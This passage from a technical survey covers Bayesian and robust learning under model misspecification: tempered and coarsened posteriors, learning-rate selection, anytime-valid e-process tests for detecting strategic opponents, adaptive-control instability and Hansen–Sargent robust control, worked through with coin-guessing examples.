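4. Add up the averages over all the data points and choose the η with the smallest total, or the largest such η if there is a tie.

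The third step is crucial. Standard Bayes would instead average the probabilities before taking the logarithm. Suppose two hypotheses have equal weight and give the next outcome probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8. Averaging the probabilities first gives 0.5 and a loss of 0.69, whereas the two separate losses average 0.92. A learner that draws one hypothesis from its posterior and predicts with that alone should expect to lose 0.92. Such a learner can't benefit from hypercompression, so it scores well only if most of its weight is on hypotheses that are good individually. The gap between the two losses is small when the posterior is concentrated, and a large total gap is a sign of misspecification.

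Grünwald and van Ommen found that the more obvious ways of choosing η failed in their regression. Choosing it by the usual Bayesian criterion gave a value close to 1, because that criterion rewards hypercompression. Cross-validation, which scores each candidate η on data held back from fitting, failed with log-loss but worked with squared error.

A theorem also supports SafeBayes. It holds when the data are independent draws from one distribution, the probabilities that any two hypotheses give an outcome never differ by more than a fixed factor, and the prior puts enough weight near the best fit. If the learner then uses the η that SafeBayes picks and averages its posteriors over all sample sizes so far, the average concentrates on the best-fitting hypotheses. Normal noise violates the second condition, so the theorem does not cover the regression, where the evidence for SafeBayes is experimental.

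### Is the best single hypothesis the right target?

In *Learning under Model Misspecification* (2019), Masegosa objects to concentrating the posterior on the best single hypothesis, because an average of hypotheses may predict better than any one of them when the class excludes the truth. For the fair coin with the class {0.25, 0.75}, both hypotheses are false, but an equal mixture predicts heads with the correct probability of 0.5. Standard Bayes drifts away from this mixture, and so does any tempered posterior with a fixed η. Even with η = 0.1, there is about a 68% chance that after 10,000 tosses the learner is more than 99% sure of one of the biases.

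Masegosa instead proposes minimising a bound on the log-loss of the average prediction. The bound is the average loss of the individual hypotheses minus a term that grows as their predictions disagree more. In the coin example, it is smallest when the two biases have equal weight. If the data are independent draws from a fixed distribution and the probability densities have an upper limit, the mixture that minimises the bound predicts at least as well as the best single hypothesis. In practice, the learner doesn't know the true distribution, so it has to minimise an estimate of the bound, which weakens the guarantee.

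The disagreement is partly about the learner's purpose. In the regression experiment, the mixture had excellent log-loss but a badly wrong curve. Grünwald and van Ommen accept that standard Bayes is the better choice there for someone who cares only about log-loss. SafeBayes is meant for people who want an accurate curve or want to know how large their errors will be.

### Coarsened posteriors and robust losses

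With a fixed η, enough data will still make the learner certain of a slightly wrong hypothesis. Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, avoid this by lowering η as the sample grows. They suppose that some ideal data follow the model exactly and that the observed data are a slightly corrupted version. Instead of conditioning on the observed data, the learner conditions on the ideal data being close to them, as measured by the KL divergence between the two sets of observed frequencies. The allowed divergence is itself uncertain, with an exponential distribution of mean 1/α. The resulting coarsened posterior is approximately a tempered one with

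η = 1 / (1 + n/α)

The effective sample size ηn then never exceeds α, however much data arrives.

Their simplest example is a test of whether a coin is fair. The two hypotheses, "exactly fair" and "any other bias, all equally likely", each start with probability one half. The experimenters want to tolerate errors that shift the share of heads by about 0.02, which corresponds to α = 1,250. Suppose the coin is fair but recording errors raise the share of heads to 0.51. After 100,000 tosses with exactly that share, standard Bayes gives the fair coin a probability of less than one in a million, while the coarsened posterior gives it about 96%. If the share is 0.56, well outside the tolerance, the coarsened posterior gives the fair coin only about 0.4%.

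Miller and Dunson also fitted a mixture of normal distributions to data from two slightly skewed groups. Standard Bayes kept adding groups as the sample grew, because it could describe the skew only by splitting each group into several normal ones. The coarsened posterior concentrated on two groups. With coarsening, however, some uncertainty always remains, and if the data turn out to be cleaner than expected, the learner is less certain than it could have been.

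Tempering scales all the data equally, so it does not change which hypothesis fits best. This makes it a poor defence against outliers. Under a normal model with variance 1, a point 10 standard deviations from the mean adds 50 more to the negative log-likelihood than a point at the mean, and a few such points can move the best fit a long way. Jewson describes a family of methods that replace the negative log-likelihood with a loss L(h, data) that the analyst chooses. The result, called a Gibbs posterior, weights each hypothesis in proportion to P(h) × exp(−η L(h, data)).

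One robust choice is the β-loss, which Lee, Liu and Nicholls (2025), in *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian Inference*, write for independent observations as

L = −(1/(β − 1)) Σ p(yᵢ)^(β−1) + (n/β) ∫ p(y)^β dy

Here p is the density that the hypothesis gives to an observation. As β approaches 1, this loss becomes equivalent to the negative log-likelihood. With β = 2, a distant outlier adds almost nothing to the sum, so moving the curve towards it gains almost nothing. The loss can also be chosen to match the task. Jewson cites Jiang and Tanner, who scored classifiers by their number of errors and proved that this improves prediction under misspecification. The simple rule that succeeded where Bayes missed the best classifier uses the same principle.

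Changing the loss changes what the learner estimates. If the model is false, the β-loss and the likelihood generally lead to different hypotheses, even with unlimited data. With many robust losses, the learner still finds the true hypothesis when the model is true, but it needs more data than it would with the likelihood.

### Choosing η for coverage

Unlike a likelihood, whose scale is fixed because probabilities sum to one, a loss has no natural scale. Doubling the loss leaves the best hypothesis unchanged but concentrates the posterior, so η has to be set by some other standard. *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (Wu and Martin, 2020) compares four methods. SafeBayes chooses η for low prediction error. Holmes and Walker set η so that the learner expects to gain as much information from the data as it would if the model were true. Lyddon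 and colleagues match the spread of the posterior to that of estimates from randomly reweighted data. Syring and Martin adjust η until credible regions from resampled data sets contain the original estimate at the intended rate.

The four did about equally well in some of Wu and Martin's simulations, and in others the misspecification was too severe for any of them. Syring and Martin's method was generally the most reliable for coverage, the only one of the four designed for that purpose. Onizuka (2026), in *Learning rate selection via weighted Fisher divergence*, notes that it is slow, because it recomputes the posterior for many resampled data sets, and that it can give a different η for each coverage level. Onizuka derives a formula instead. In its simplest form it is

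η = tr(V) / tr(J)

where J is again the covariance of the log-likelihood's gradient and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. This value is never larger than the one from Lyddon and colleagues, tr(VJ⁻¹V)/tr(V), so it gives wider intervals. With a single parameter, both formulas reduce to V/J.

With several parameters, there may be no single η that matches the posterior's covariance to the sampling error. Tamano and Tomo (2025) state in *Location-Scale Calibration for Generalized Posteriors* that such an η exists only if J is proportional to V. For example, suppose an analyst estimates two unrelated means and assumes a variance of 1 for each, when the true variances are 4 and 1/4. The table shows how often nominal 95% intervals would cover each mean in large samples.

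| Learning rate | Coverage, variance 4 | Coverage, variance 1/4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (standard Bayes) | 67% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.25 | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 4 | 38% | 95% |
| 0.47 (Onizuka's formula) | 85% | Over 99.9% |
| 2.125 (Lyddon and colleagues) | 50% | 99% |

Tamano and Tomo solve this by correcting the posterior afterwards. They draw samples from it, then stretch and rotate them around a central estimate so that their covariance matches the estimated sampling error. They prove that the corrected regions have the right coverage in large samples for any learning rate η in a fixed positive range, assuming a fixed number of parameters and a well-behaved loss. The coverage is for the best-fitting parameter, or a slightly shifted version if the analyst adds a penalty.

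Another proposal, by Zafar and Nicholls, is to choose the smallest η that passes a posterior predictive check, which compares the real data with data simulated from the fitted model. In *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?* (2026), Le proves that this cannot work for a standard class of linear regressions with normal noise. If the noise variance is known and the prior is flat, tempering widens the posterior around the same central estimate. The check scores the real data at that estimate and each simulated data set at the parameters that produced it, so the simulated score depends only on the noise. Neither score depends on η, so either every learning rate passes or none does. If the variance is unknown and the analyst uses the standard uninformative prior, the result depends on η but not on the data, so the analyst could work out the chosen η before collecting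 any data.

In Le's simulations with 80 observations, the check always selected the smallest available η, 0.1. The resulting 90% prediction intervals contained 97% to 99% of new observations and were 1.5 to 1.9 times as wide as those from η = 1. The exact result no longer holds when priors are strongly informative. Le does not dispute the good results that Zafar and Nicholls reported for a much more complex model of how word meanings change.

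### Does η matter for prediction?

If the goal is prediction, the choice of η may hardly matter once there is enough data. In *Predictive performance of power posteriors*, McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024) prove that as the sample grows, the predictions for all learning rates in a fixed positive range converge to those of the single hypothesis that maximises the likelihood. The result holds even if the model is false, provided the posterior concentrates around the best fit. This happens because η controls how widely the posterior spreads around that fit, and the spread shrinks to zero as the sample grows. If the best-fitting hypothesis makes badly calibrated forecasts, tempering will not correct them.

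This does not contradict the regression experiment, because the posterior there had not yet concentrated at the sample sizes where standard Bayes did badly. McLatchie and colleagues agree that tempering can help in small samples. Their theorem also does not cover coarsened posteriors, because it allows η to fall towards zero only if the effective sample size ηn keeps growing, and coarsening holds ηn below α.

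Lee and colleagues defend choosing η by prediction on the ground that many applications have few observations per parameter. They keep the training data fixed and score each η on a growing set of held-out data. If the goal is to predict single observations, they add up the log-loss on each held-out point separately. If it is to estimate the best-fitting parameter, they score the held-out points jointly, which favours posteriors with high density at that parameter. The two criteria can favour different values of η on the same data.

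### Is a tempered posterior still a belief?

Some statisticians, following Bissiri, Holmes and Walker, regard a loss-based posterior as a legitimate update of beliefs. McAlinn and Takanashi (2026) disagree in most cases. In *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?*, they prove that such a posterior is an ordinary Bayesian one, for some likelihood and the same prior, only if the loss is a negative log-likelihood up to a scale factor and a term that depends only on the data. They call any other loss-based posterior a decision posterior, meaning a rule for choosing hypotheses at random that balances expected loss against departure from a default.

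Both cases arise with coins. If the class is {0.25, 0.75} and η = 1/2, the tempered likelihoods of a single toss are proportional to √0.25 and √0.75, or about 0.366 and 0.634 when rescaled to sum to one. The tempered learner therefore has the same weights as a standard Bayesian whose class is {0.366, 0.634}. But if the class contains every bias from 0 to 1, no substitute class gives a standard Bayesian the same weights as the tempered learner.

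Bayesians often compare models by the probability each gave to the data. A decision posterior provides no such number, because adding a term to the loss that depends only on the data changes the normalising constant but not the posterior. McAlinn and Takanashi also conclude that a decision posterior's η has to be calibrated, since no probability model fixes its value. Miller and Dunson can avoid the objection, at least for the exact coarsened posterior, because it comes from ordinary conditioning on a vaguer event.

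### Tempering in the guessing game

Now let a tempered learner with the class {0.25, 0.75} and equal priors play the countering opponent. After H heads and T tails,

log-odds of 0.75 against 0.25 = η × (H − T) × log 3

The learner guesses heads if this number is positive or zero and tails if it is negative. For any η above zero, the sign depends only on H − T. In round one, the tempered and standard learners both guess heads. If their guesses have matched up to some round, the opponent's replies have matched too, so H − T is the same for both and so is the next guess. By induction, every guess matches, so the tempered learner loses all 100 rounds. The argument still works if η changes from round to round, as it does in a coarsened posterior. With η = 0, the learner would guess heads every time and lose to an opponent who always picked tails.

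SafeBayes responds to this opponent by choosing the smallest η on its list. The moves alternate between tails and heads, so whatever the learner infers from one toss makes its next prediction worse, and the smallest η gives the lowest total loss. With η = 2⁻⁸, before each even-numbered round the learner expects to gain only about 0.001, compared with 0.25 under standard Bayes. Its forecasts are almost exactly 50%, the long-run share of heads, but it still loses 1 in every round.

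Unequal priors would let η affect some of the guesses, and a different loss might too, but the opponent could compute the new guesses just as easily. The SafeBayes theorem doesn't apply here because it assumes that the data are independent draws from a fixed distribution. The class {0.25, 0.75} does satisfy the theorem's condition on probabilities, since neither hypothesis gives any outcome more than three times the probability that the other does. Even if the theorem applied, it would guarantee only a good fit, not good performance against an opponent who can predict the learner's guesses. Exponential-weights algorithms use the same formula as tempering, but they treat the weights as probabilities for choosing an action at random, so the opponent cannot predict the action with certainty.

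## Can a learner find out that all its hypotheses are wrong?

A learner cannot tell from its posterior that every hypothesis in its class is false, because the posterior only compares the hypotheses with each other. Suppose the learner assumes that a coin's probability of heads is either 0.25 or 0.75, and gives the two hypotheses equal priors. After 50 heads and 50 tails, each still has a posterior probability of one half. Yet a coin with a 0.75 probability of heads would give 50 or fewer heads in only about one in 15 million runs of 100 tosses.

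If the class contains only one hypothesis, that hypothesis has a posterior probability of 1 whatever the learner observes. *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (2015), which studies agents that hold hypotheses about each other's behaviour, calls a class critical if it can lead the learner into an endless cycle in which the learner keeps believing its actions are right, although the task requires different ones.

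Gelman and Shalizi (2010) argue in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* that adding a hypothesis called "none of the above" is more than a small technical fix. The learner would need to know how probable the data are if every listed hypothesis is false, and even if someone could calculate that probability, including it would generally change the posterior a great deal. With coins, the learner might let "none of the above" give every sequence of tosses the same probability. But this is the same as adding a fair-coin hypothesis, and all three of the learner's hypotheses may still be false.

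### Comparing real data with simulated data

The statistician George Box argued in 1980 that scientists need Bayes' rule to fit a model and significance tests to criticise it. Gelman and Shalizi build on his work. They compare the situation to an employer who can't fully monitor an employee: the Bayesian software proceeds as if some hypothesis in the class were exactly true, while the scientist who uses it knows better and has to inspect the results. Their main tool for doing so is the posterior predictive check:

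1. Compute the posterior from the real data y.
2. Draw a hypothesis from the posterior and use it to simulate a data set y_rep of the same size.
3. Calculate a statistic T for both data sets, chosen so that large values indicate a poor fit.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, and record how often the simulated value is at least as large as the real one.

That share estimates the posterior predictive p-value, Pr(T(y_rep) ≥ T(y) | y). If T is the number of tosses that landed on the less common side, it is 50 for the data above but usually about 25 for data simulated from either bias. Only about one simulation in 22 million reaches 50, so the check reveals a misfit that the posterior did not show.

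Gelman and Shalizi usually check a model with graphs rather than p-values. In a study of American voting, Gelman and co-workers first assumed that income had the same effect on votes in every state. Plots of the survey responses against the fitted curves showed that this was wrong. When the researchers let the effect vary, they found a much wider gap between how rich and poor people voted in poor states, such as Mississippi, than in rich ones, such as Connecticut. Gelman and Shalizi accept that any model in social science would fail some check given enough data. They check a model to find out how it fails and whether the failure affects the conclusions.

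Some Bayesians object to testing whether all of a learner's hypotheses are wrong. Gelman and Shalizi quote a textbook by Mark Schervish, according to which pure significance tests have no role in the Bayesian framework. This view assumes that the prior already covers every explanation the learner takes seriously. On this view, any better explanation should have been in the class from the start, and a low p-value alone is no reason to drop the best one available. Gelman and Shalizi reply that nobody can list every explanation in advance, and that physicists knew Newtonian physics had problems before they had relativity or quantum mechanics to replace it. Their reply is especially convincing when the learner can act without relying on its model. For example, a player who keeps losing the guessing game can start choosing by coin toss without first working out what the opponent is doing.

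A more practical weakness is that the check uses the data twice, to fit the model and then to judge it. Suppose an analyst assumes normal data with a known variance, puts a flat prior on the mean, and uses the sample mean as the test statistic T. The posterior is centred on the sample mean, so half of the simulated means exceed it and the p-value is 0.5 whatever the data. Le notes that even when the model is true, posterior predictive p-values tend to stay away from 0 and 1, which makes the check lenient.

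In the same model, a statistic T based on the log-likelihood can work better. Le shows that in large samples its p-value approaches 0 when the true variance is larger than the assumed one and 1 when it is smaller. Statisticians still disagree about how much the leniency matters and how best to correct it. A learner can avoid using the data twice by judging each prediction only on observations that arrive after the prediction.

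### Tests that allow constant monitoring

A learner that acts every round would ideally check its hypothesis class every round too, but an ordinary test's error rate applies only to a single look at the data. If the learner repeats a standard 5% test after each new observation, it will almost certainly reject a true hypothesis eventually. Such repeated checking is common. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) cites a survey in which 56% of over 2,000 psychologists admitted checking whether their results were significant before deciding whether to collect more data.

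Ramdas and colleagues review tests that remain valid under this kind of monitoring. The idea is to treat evidence against a hypothesis P as the winnings of a gambler who bets against it at the odds P implies. The gambler starts with a capital of 1. Before each observation, they choose a rival distribution Q, and when the outcome x arrives, their capital is multiplied by q(x)/p(x). If P is true, the expected multiplier is

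Σ p(x) × q(x)/p(x) = Σ q(x) = 1

so the gambler expects to break even. (If Q gives some outcomes zero probability, the multiplier can be zero, and a gambler with no capital can never recover.) If Q is true instead, no other bet makes the logarithm of the capital grow faster on average, and the rate of growth is the KL divergence of P from Q.

To test a whole class, the gambler keeps a separate account against each hypothesis and reports the smallest balance:

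E_t = min over h of [Q(data) / P(data | h)]

This is an example of an e-process. If some hypothesis in the class is true, then E_t can never exceed the balance of the account that bets against the truth. Ville's inequality, which the mathematician Jean Ville proved in 1939, then gives

Pr(E_t ≥ 1/α at any time t) ≤ α

Suppose a gambler starts with a capital of 1 and quits on reaching 20. The bets are fair, so the gambler's expected final capital is at most 1. The chance of reaching 20 is therefore at most 1/20, since a higher chance would push the expected capital above 1. In the same way, a learner that rejects its class when E_t reaches 20 has at most a 5% chance of ever rejecting a class that contains the truth, however often it checks and even if the observations are not independent. The textbook *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) describes the result as a version of Markov's inequality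 that holds at all times at once.

A threshold of 20 can be stricter than necessary, because the capital usually overshoots it. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) derives lower thresholds with the same error rate. The lowest ones require the learner to commit to a final round N, and the guarantee may not hold if the learner keeps monitoring after N.

For the class {0.25, 0.75}, the separate accounts are essential. A single account has to use bets that are not expected to gain at either bias. But the fair coin's probabilities are the average of the two, so such bets are not expected to gain against a fair coin either. With separate accounts, the learner can bet on a fair coin against each bias. Every head and tail together multiply both balances by

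(0.5 × 0.5) / (0.75 × 0.25) = 4/3

Against the countering opponent, whose moves alternate between tails and heads, E_t therefore grows by a factor of 4/3 every two rounds, reaching about 17.8 after round 20 and 23.7 after round 22. If the learner then switches permanently to fair-coin guessing, its expected loss stays at 22 however long the game lasts. The drawback is a risk of at most 5% that it will make the same switch against an opponent who really does toss a biased coin, and so give up 0.5 per round.

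No test can be much faster without more false alarms. Agrawal, Ram and Ramdas (2025), in *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests*, prove that for independent draws from a fixed distribution Q,

expected rounds to rejection ≥ log(1/α) / (smallest KL divergence of a hypothesis from Q)

For α = 0.05 the numerator is about 3. For a fair coin and the class {0.25, 0.75} the denominator is 0.144, so any such test needs about 21 rounds on average.

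### Testing a model of another player

This test succeeds because the countering opponent's moves include too many heads for one hypothesis and too many tails for the other. If the learner adds the fair coin to its class, the opponent's moves are still half heads, and any check of that frequency alone will pass. The learner still loses every round, because the opponent chooses each move to counter the learner's guess. Passing a check is evidence for a model only if the check would probably have failed if the model were wrong, a requirement the philosopher Deborah Mayo calls severity.

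People's play shows the same problem. *Nonparametric Strategy Test* (Ganzfried, 2023) describes a rock-paper-scissors player who cycles through the three moves in order. This player uses each move a third of the time, as a perfect randomiser would, yet an opponent who spots the pattern wins every round. Ganzfried tested 500 people who had each played 50 rounds against a computer. At the 5% level, a test of how often they used each move rejected random play for 36 of them, while a test that counts unbroken runs of the same move rejected it for 210.

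Ganzfried combines the two tests, using a stricter significance level for each, and rejects random play for 195 people. The paper concludes that the other 305 were playing randomly, which is too strong because 50 rounds may be too few to reveal a weak pattern. Neither test checks whether a player's moves depend on what the opponent does.

*Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?* (Albrecht and Ramamoorthy, 2019) develops a more general test for models of other agents, including models that use the entire history to predict each action. For every past round, the algorithm draws an action from the model's prediction, producing an imitation of the agent's record. It then scores the real and imitation records by how well they match the predictions, for example by comparing the predicted probability of each action with that of the most likely action. It uses further imitations to estimate how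 much the scores would differ if the model were correct, and rejects the model if the actual difference is too unusual by that estimate.

In simulations of 10,000 rounds with agents that ignored the other player, the best scores were correct nearly 100% of the time. A score based only on overall action frequencies was very bad at detecting false models, because all of these agents used their actions about equally often in the long run. Combining it with another score fixed this, but sometimes made detection slower.

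The results were more mixed with agents that adapted to the learner. The algorithm usually kept true models, but it often failed to reject false ones because the learner's actions never prompted the behaviour that would have shown they were false. Detection improved when the learner acted at random, especially for agents controlled by decision trees. Such probing has drawbacks, and it works less well if the other agent can recognise it, which is also a common concern in testing AI systems. The algorithm also recalculates its p-value as play continues, so the chance of rejecting a true model at some point can exceed its 1% significance level.

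Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems*, use e-processes to avoid this limitation. One of their tests checks whether players are in a Nash equilibrium, without needing to know which one. In each round, it compares a player's payoff with what some fixed alternative action would have earned, and multiplies the capital by

1 − λ × (actual payoff − alternative payoff)

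where payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and λ is the size of the bet. In equilibrium no alternative does better on average, so the capital does not tend to grow. A separate test checks whether a player is following a known policy, using likelihood ratios.

In a simulated soccer game, one player mixed a share ε of a timid policy into its equilibrium policy. Detection time grew like 1/ε², as the theory predicts, so a deviation half as large took about four times as long to detect. Detection time scaled the same way in a predator–prey game, where the monitor was not given ε and spread its bets over several values. The analysis covers only players who keep deviating in the same way, and does not address how learning agents would respond to being caught.

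A deceiver may also need to test its model of its adversary. In *Dynamic Hypergames for Synthesis of Deceptive Strategies with Temporal Logic Objectives*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2020) designed a planner that misleads an adversary about a robot's goal. They added a detector for errors in the planner's model of the adversary, because the deception may fail if that model is wrong.

### How much can an opponent win without being caught?

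An opponent who knows about the test can avoid detection by cheating less. In our own calculation for the guessing game, the learner's class is {0.25, 0.5, 0.75} and its guesses are still predictable. The opponent mismatches each guess with probability 1/2 + e, where e is small, so the learner loses 2e per round on average. The learner cannot detect this from its model, because the opponent favours whichever side has come up less often, which keeps the share of heads close to one half.

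The learner can test for the dependence directly by betting that the opponent will mismatch its guess. If it knew e, the best bet would multiply its capital by 1 + 2e after each loss and by 1 − 2e after each win. The logarithm of the capital would then grow by about 2e² per round, which is the KL divergence of a fair coin from one with bias 1/2 + e. Since the mismatches are independent, the bound from Agrawal and colleagues applies:

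expected rounds to detection ≥ log(20) / 2e² ≈ 3 / (2e²)

expected loss by then ≥ 2e × 3 / (2e²) = 3/e

With e = 0.1, detection takes at least about 150 rounds, and the learner loses 30 units in that time. With e = 0.01, it takes about 15,000 rounds, and the learner loses 300. A stealthier opponent therefore wins less per round but more in total, if the game lasts long enough. In practice, the learner doesn't know e. Agrawal and colleagues prove that a test which must eventually detect arbitrarily small deviations takes longer to detect some of them, by a factor that grows extremely slowly. Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, report a similar difficulty in poker, where evidence about opponents who deviate slightly in many situations can accumulate too slowly to act on.

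An opponent can also delay rejection by playing fairly at first. Suppose the learner always bets as if e = 0.1. An opponent that counters it every round would push the learner's capital past 20 in 17 rounds. But if the opponent first plays 1,000 fair rounds, with equal numbers of wins and losses, the capital falls to about one billionth. The opponent can then beat the learner 129 times in a row before the test rejects.

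The learner can still limit the damage, because each loss increases its capital by a known factor. If it bets as if the mismatch rate were 1/2 + e, and n rounds have passed without a rejection, then its total loss is less than about

3/(2e) + e × n

This holds for any opponent, including one who knows the test and changes tactics midway, because the capital depends only on the numbers of wins and losses. A learner that knows the game will last n rounds can minimise the bound by setting e = √(3/(2n)), which gives a maximum loss of about √(6n). For 10,000 rounds that is about 245 units, or less than 0.025 per round. If the learner switches permanently to fair-coin guessing after a rejection, its total expected loss also stays within about this limit. So a predictable learner can have a safety guarantee even if all its hypotheses are false, as long as it tests its own losses and has a safe action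 to switch to.

*Test-then-Punish* (Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues, 2026) studies the same trade-off in repeated games where players agree to cooperate. Each player has promised to choose actions with certain probabilities, but the others see only the actions. If a test suggests that someone has broken the agreement, everyone switches permanently to a punishment strategy. When payoffs lie between 0 and 1, a player whose action probabilities stay within ε of the agreed ones gains at most ε per round on average. The test can therefore ignore very small deviations, while larger ones lead to punishment. The threat deters players only if they care enough about future payoffs, and they must care more when detection is slower.

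Capitaine and colleagues offer two versions of the test. One uses an e-process, which limits the chance of ever punishing an innocent player, but its guarantee covers only opponents who deviate in the same way every round. The other divides the game into blocks and tests each one separately. It can handle arbitrary deviations because it ignores good behaviour in earlier blocks. However, every block brings another chance of a false alarm, and this version has no limit on false alarms over the whole game.

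### What to do after a rejection

Gelman and Shalizi treat a failed check as a reason to enlarge the class. In the voting study, the model that let the effect of income vary by state failed in turn after the 2008 election, when the researchers wanted separate estimates for different ethnic groups. They responded with a model that also allowed curved relationships between income and votes. This can continue as long as new patterns keep appearing in the data, and Jewson warns that even very complex models may be misspecified. The learner also has to test the enlarged class on new observations, because the new hypotheses were based on the old ones, and testing on those would make the hypotheses look better than they are.

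Unlike survey respondents, the countering opponent changes its behavior to defeat the learner's latest model. Suppose the learner adds the hypothesis that the opponent mismatches whatever the learner's old program would have guessed. This hypothesis fits all the past rounds, so the learner starts guessing the opposite of what the old program would. But the opponent can run the new program too, and it mismatches the new guesses instead. Each enlargement of the class therefore leads to another run of losses before the next rejection.

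The alternative is to stop relying on the class. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy suggest defaulting to a maximin strategy when the learner keeps rejecting its model. In the guessing game, this means tossing a fair coin. If the switch is permanent, a false alarm makes the learner abandon a correct model for good, but if the learner later returns to its old model, a patient opponent gets another chance to exploit it. Some methods in robust control avoid a complete switch by using the results of a check to set the degree of caution.

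A strategic agent may also want the test to reject. In games where the learner's cautious strategy benefits the other player, that player can behave strangely until the learner abandons a model that had been accurate. Ville's inequality does not prevent this, because it limits false alarms only when the data come from a hypothesis in the class, and data produced by the strange behaviour do not.

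## What does robust control guarantee when the model is wrong?

An adaptive controller learns while it acts. An adaptive autopilot, for example, keeps adjusting its own settings until the aircraft responds like a reference model. By 1980, engineers had proved that several such algorithms were stable, meaning that errors die out from any starting point. *Robustness of Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1982) showed that these controllers could become unstable if the model of the system left out even a small, fast part of it.

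### The Rohrs counterexample

The proofs assumed that the designer knew the structure of the plant (the system under control), including its number of poles. Each pole describes one way in which the plant's response dies away or grows. Real plants always have some fast dynamics that the model omits. In the best-known simulations, the designer's model was 2/(s + 1), which is standard notation for a system whose output approaches twice its input over a second or so. The actual plant was

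2/(s + 1) × 229/(s² + 30s + 229)

The second factor settles about fifteen times as fast as the first and has almost no effect on slow signals.

The part of the system missing from the model delays fast inputs. If the input oscillates about 2.6 times per second, the output lags by half a cycle, so a correction meant to reduce the error increases it. The controller also responds more and more strongly to an oscillation that persists, until the system becomes unstable. The stability proofs excluded this by assuming strict positive realness, which keeps the lag below a quarter of a cycle. Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly (1985) point out that small unmodelled time constants can destroy this property.

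A disturbance at any frequency can cause a different failure. The controller changes each setting at a rate proportional to the error times a measured signal. Suppose a disturbance adds A sin ωt to the error and B sin ωt to the signal. Their product averages AB/2 instead of zero, so after time t the setting has drifted by about ABt/2. In one simulation, the controller only had to hold the output at zero against a constant disturbance of 0.000003. The output looked steady for a long time while one setting drifted, and then the system became unstable. Rohrs and colleagues concluded that none of the algorithms they had studied was reliable enough for engineers to use.

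Anderson (2005), in *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution*, describes the counterexample as an attempt to disqualify all adaptive control. He agrees that practitioners had good reason for distrust, but argues that explaining the failures and providing remedies can restore confidence. One of his explanations is that a model fitted under one controller may be valid only for similar controllers, so a large controller change based on that model can cause instability.

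An unstable adaptive controller contributed to the crash of an X-15 rocket plane in the 1960s. Nguyen's *Adaptive Control for Linear Uncertain Systems with Unmodeled Dynamics Revisited* reviews the main ways to prevent such instability. A dead band stops the learning when the error is small, and projection keeps the controller's settings within a fixed range. The σ modification adds a pull of strength σ towards a default, so a steady push of size d moves a setting by only d/σ instead of moving it forever.

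With these repairs, the output no longer tracks the target exactly. In one of Nguyen's examples, a delay of 0.002 seconds made the standard controller unstable. A modified controller could tolerate a delay of up to about 0.28 seconds, but its output settled at 1.5 when the target was 1. The designer also needs an upper bound on the model's error. If the error could destabilise the plant, doubling this bound reduces the largest setting that Nguyen's theorem allows to a quarter of its previous value.

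### Planning for the worst nearby distribution

Robust control takes the possible error into account when choosing an action. The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent adapted a criterion from control theory that imagines an adversary who can replace the learner's model q with any other distribution p, but pays a penalty for moving away from q. The value of an action with payoff u is

V_λ = min over p of [E_p(u) + (1/λ) × KL(p‖q)]

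The learner chooses the action with the highest value. λ measures its concern that the model is misspecified. When λ is close to zero, the adversary's penalty for changing the model is so large that the value is close to the ordinary expected payoff. As λ grows, the value approaches the worst payoff that has positive probability under the model.

To solve the minimisation, let p* be the distribution that multiplies each outcome's probability under q by exp(−λu) and rescales the results to sum to one. Writing out KL(p‖p*) and rearranging gives, for every p,

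E_p(u) + (1/λ) × KL(p‖q) = −(1/λ) log E_q[exp(−λu)] + (1/λ) × KL(p‖p*)

Only the last term depends on p, and it is smallest, at zero, when p = p*. Therefore

V_λ = −(1/λ) log E_q[exp(−λu)]

Suppose the learner can bet on a guess that has probability 0.75 of being right under its model. It gets 1 if the guess is right, −1 if the guess is wrong, and 0 if it doesn't bet. The value of betting is −(1/λ) log(0.75e^(−λ) + 0.25e^λ).

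| Concern λ | Chance of winning that the adversary picks | Value of betting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the limit) | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 0.55 | 0.5 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.05 |
| log 3, about 1.10 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.05 | −0.33 |

The learner bets if λ is below log 3 and sits out if it is above.

### The floor under the true payoff

The criterion also limits how badly the action can turn out. Since V_λ is a minimum over all distributions, any true distribution p satisfies

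E_p(u) ≥ V_λ − KL(p‖q)/λ

If the guess is right half the time, the divergence is 0.144, and with λ = 1 the floor is 0.05 − 0.14, or about −0.1, while the true expected payoff is 0. With λ = 0.55 the floor is exactly 0, because the adversary would then pick a fair coin.

Against an opponent who always mismatches the guess, the divergence is log(1/0.25) = log 4, or about 1.39. The floor becomes −1.34 for λ = 1 and −1.03 for λ = 2. In general it is

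−(1/λ) log(e^λ + 3e^(−λ))

which is below −1 for every λ. The learner can't lose more than 1 per round anyway, so this floor is empty. The imaginary adversary pays for each departure from the model, but a real opponent doesn't.

A learner with λ above log 3 is still safe in this game, because it sits out. But it also sits out when the model is right, and gives up 0.5 per round.

In the original guessing game the learner can't sit out, but it can randomise. Suppose the model says that heads has probability 0.75, and the learner guesses heads with probability r. For λ above 0.55, the criterion is highest when

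2r − 1 = log 3 / (2λ)

so greater concern moves the learner towards a fair coin. An opponent who knows the program, but can't see the private toss, can win at most log 3 / (2λ) per round by always picking tails. With λ = 10, that is about 0.055. This is a genuine safety guarantee, though the learner would earn only about 0.027 per round if its model were right.

### Structured and unstructured models

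A learner usually has several models and may doubt both which is best and whether any is true. Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2021), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, separate these doubts. Structured models have a scientific or practical motivation, such as an economic theory with interpretable parameters. Unstructured models are other distributions that the decision maker considers only to see what happens if every structured model is wrong. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues call the unstructured models a protective belt.

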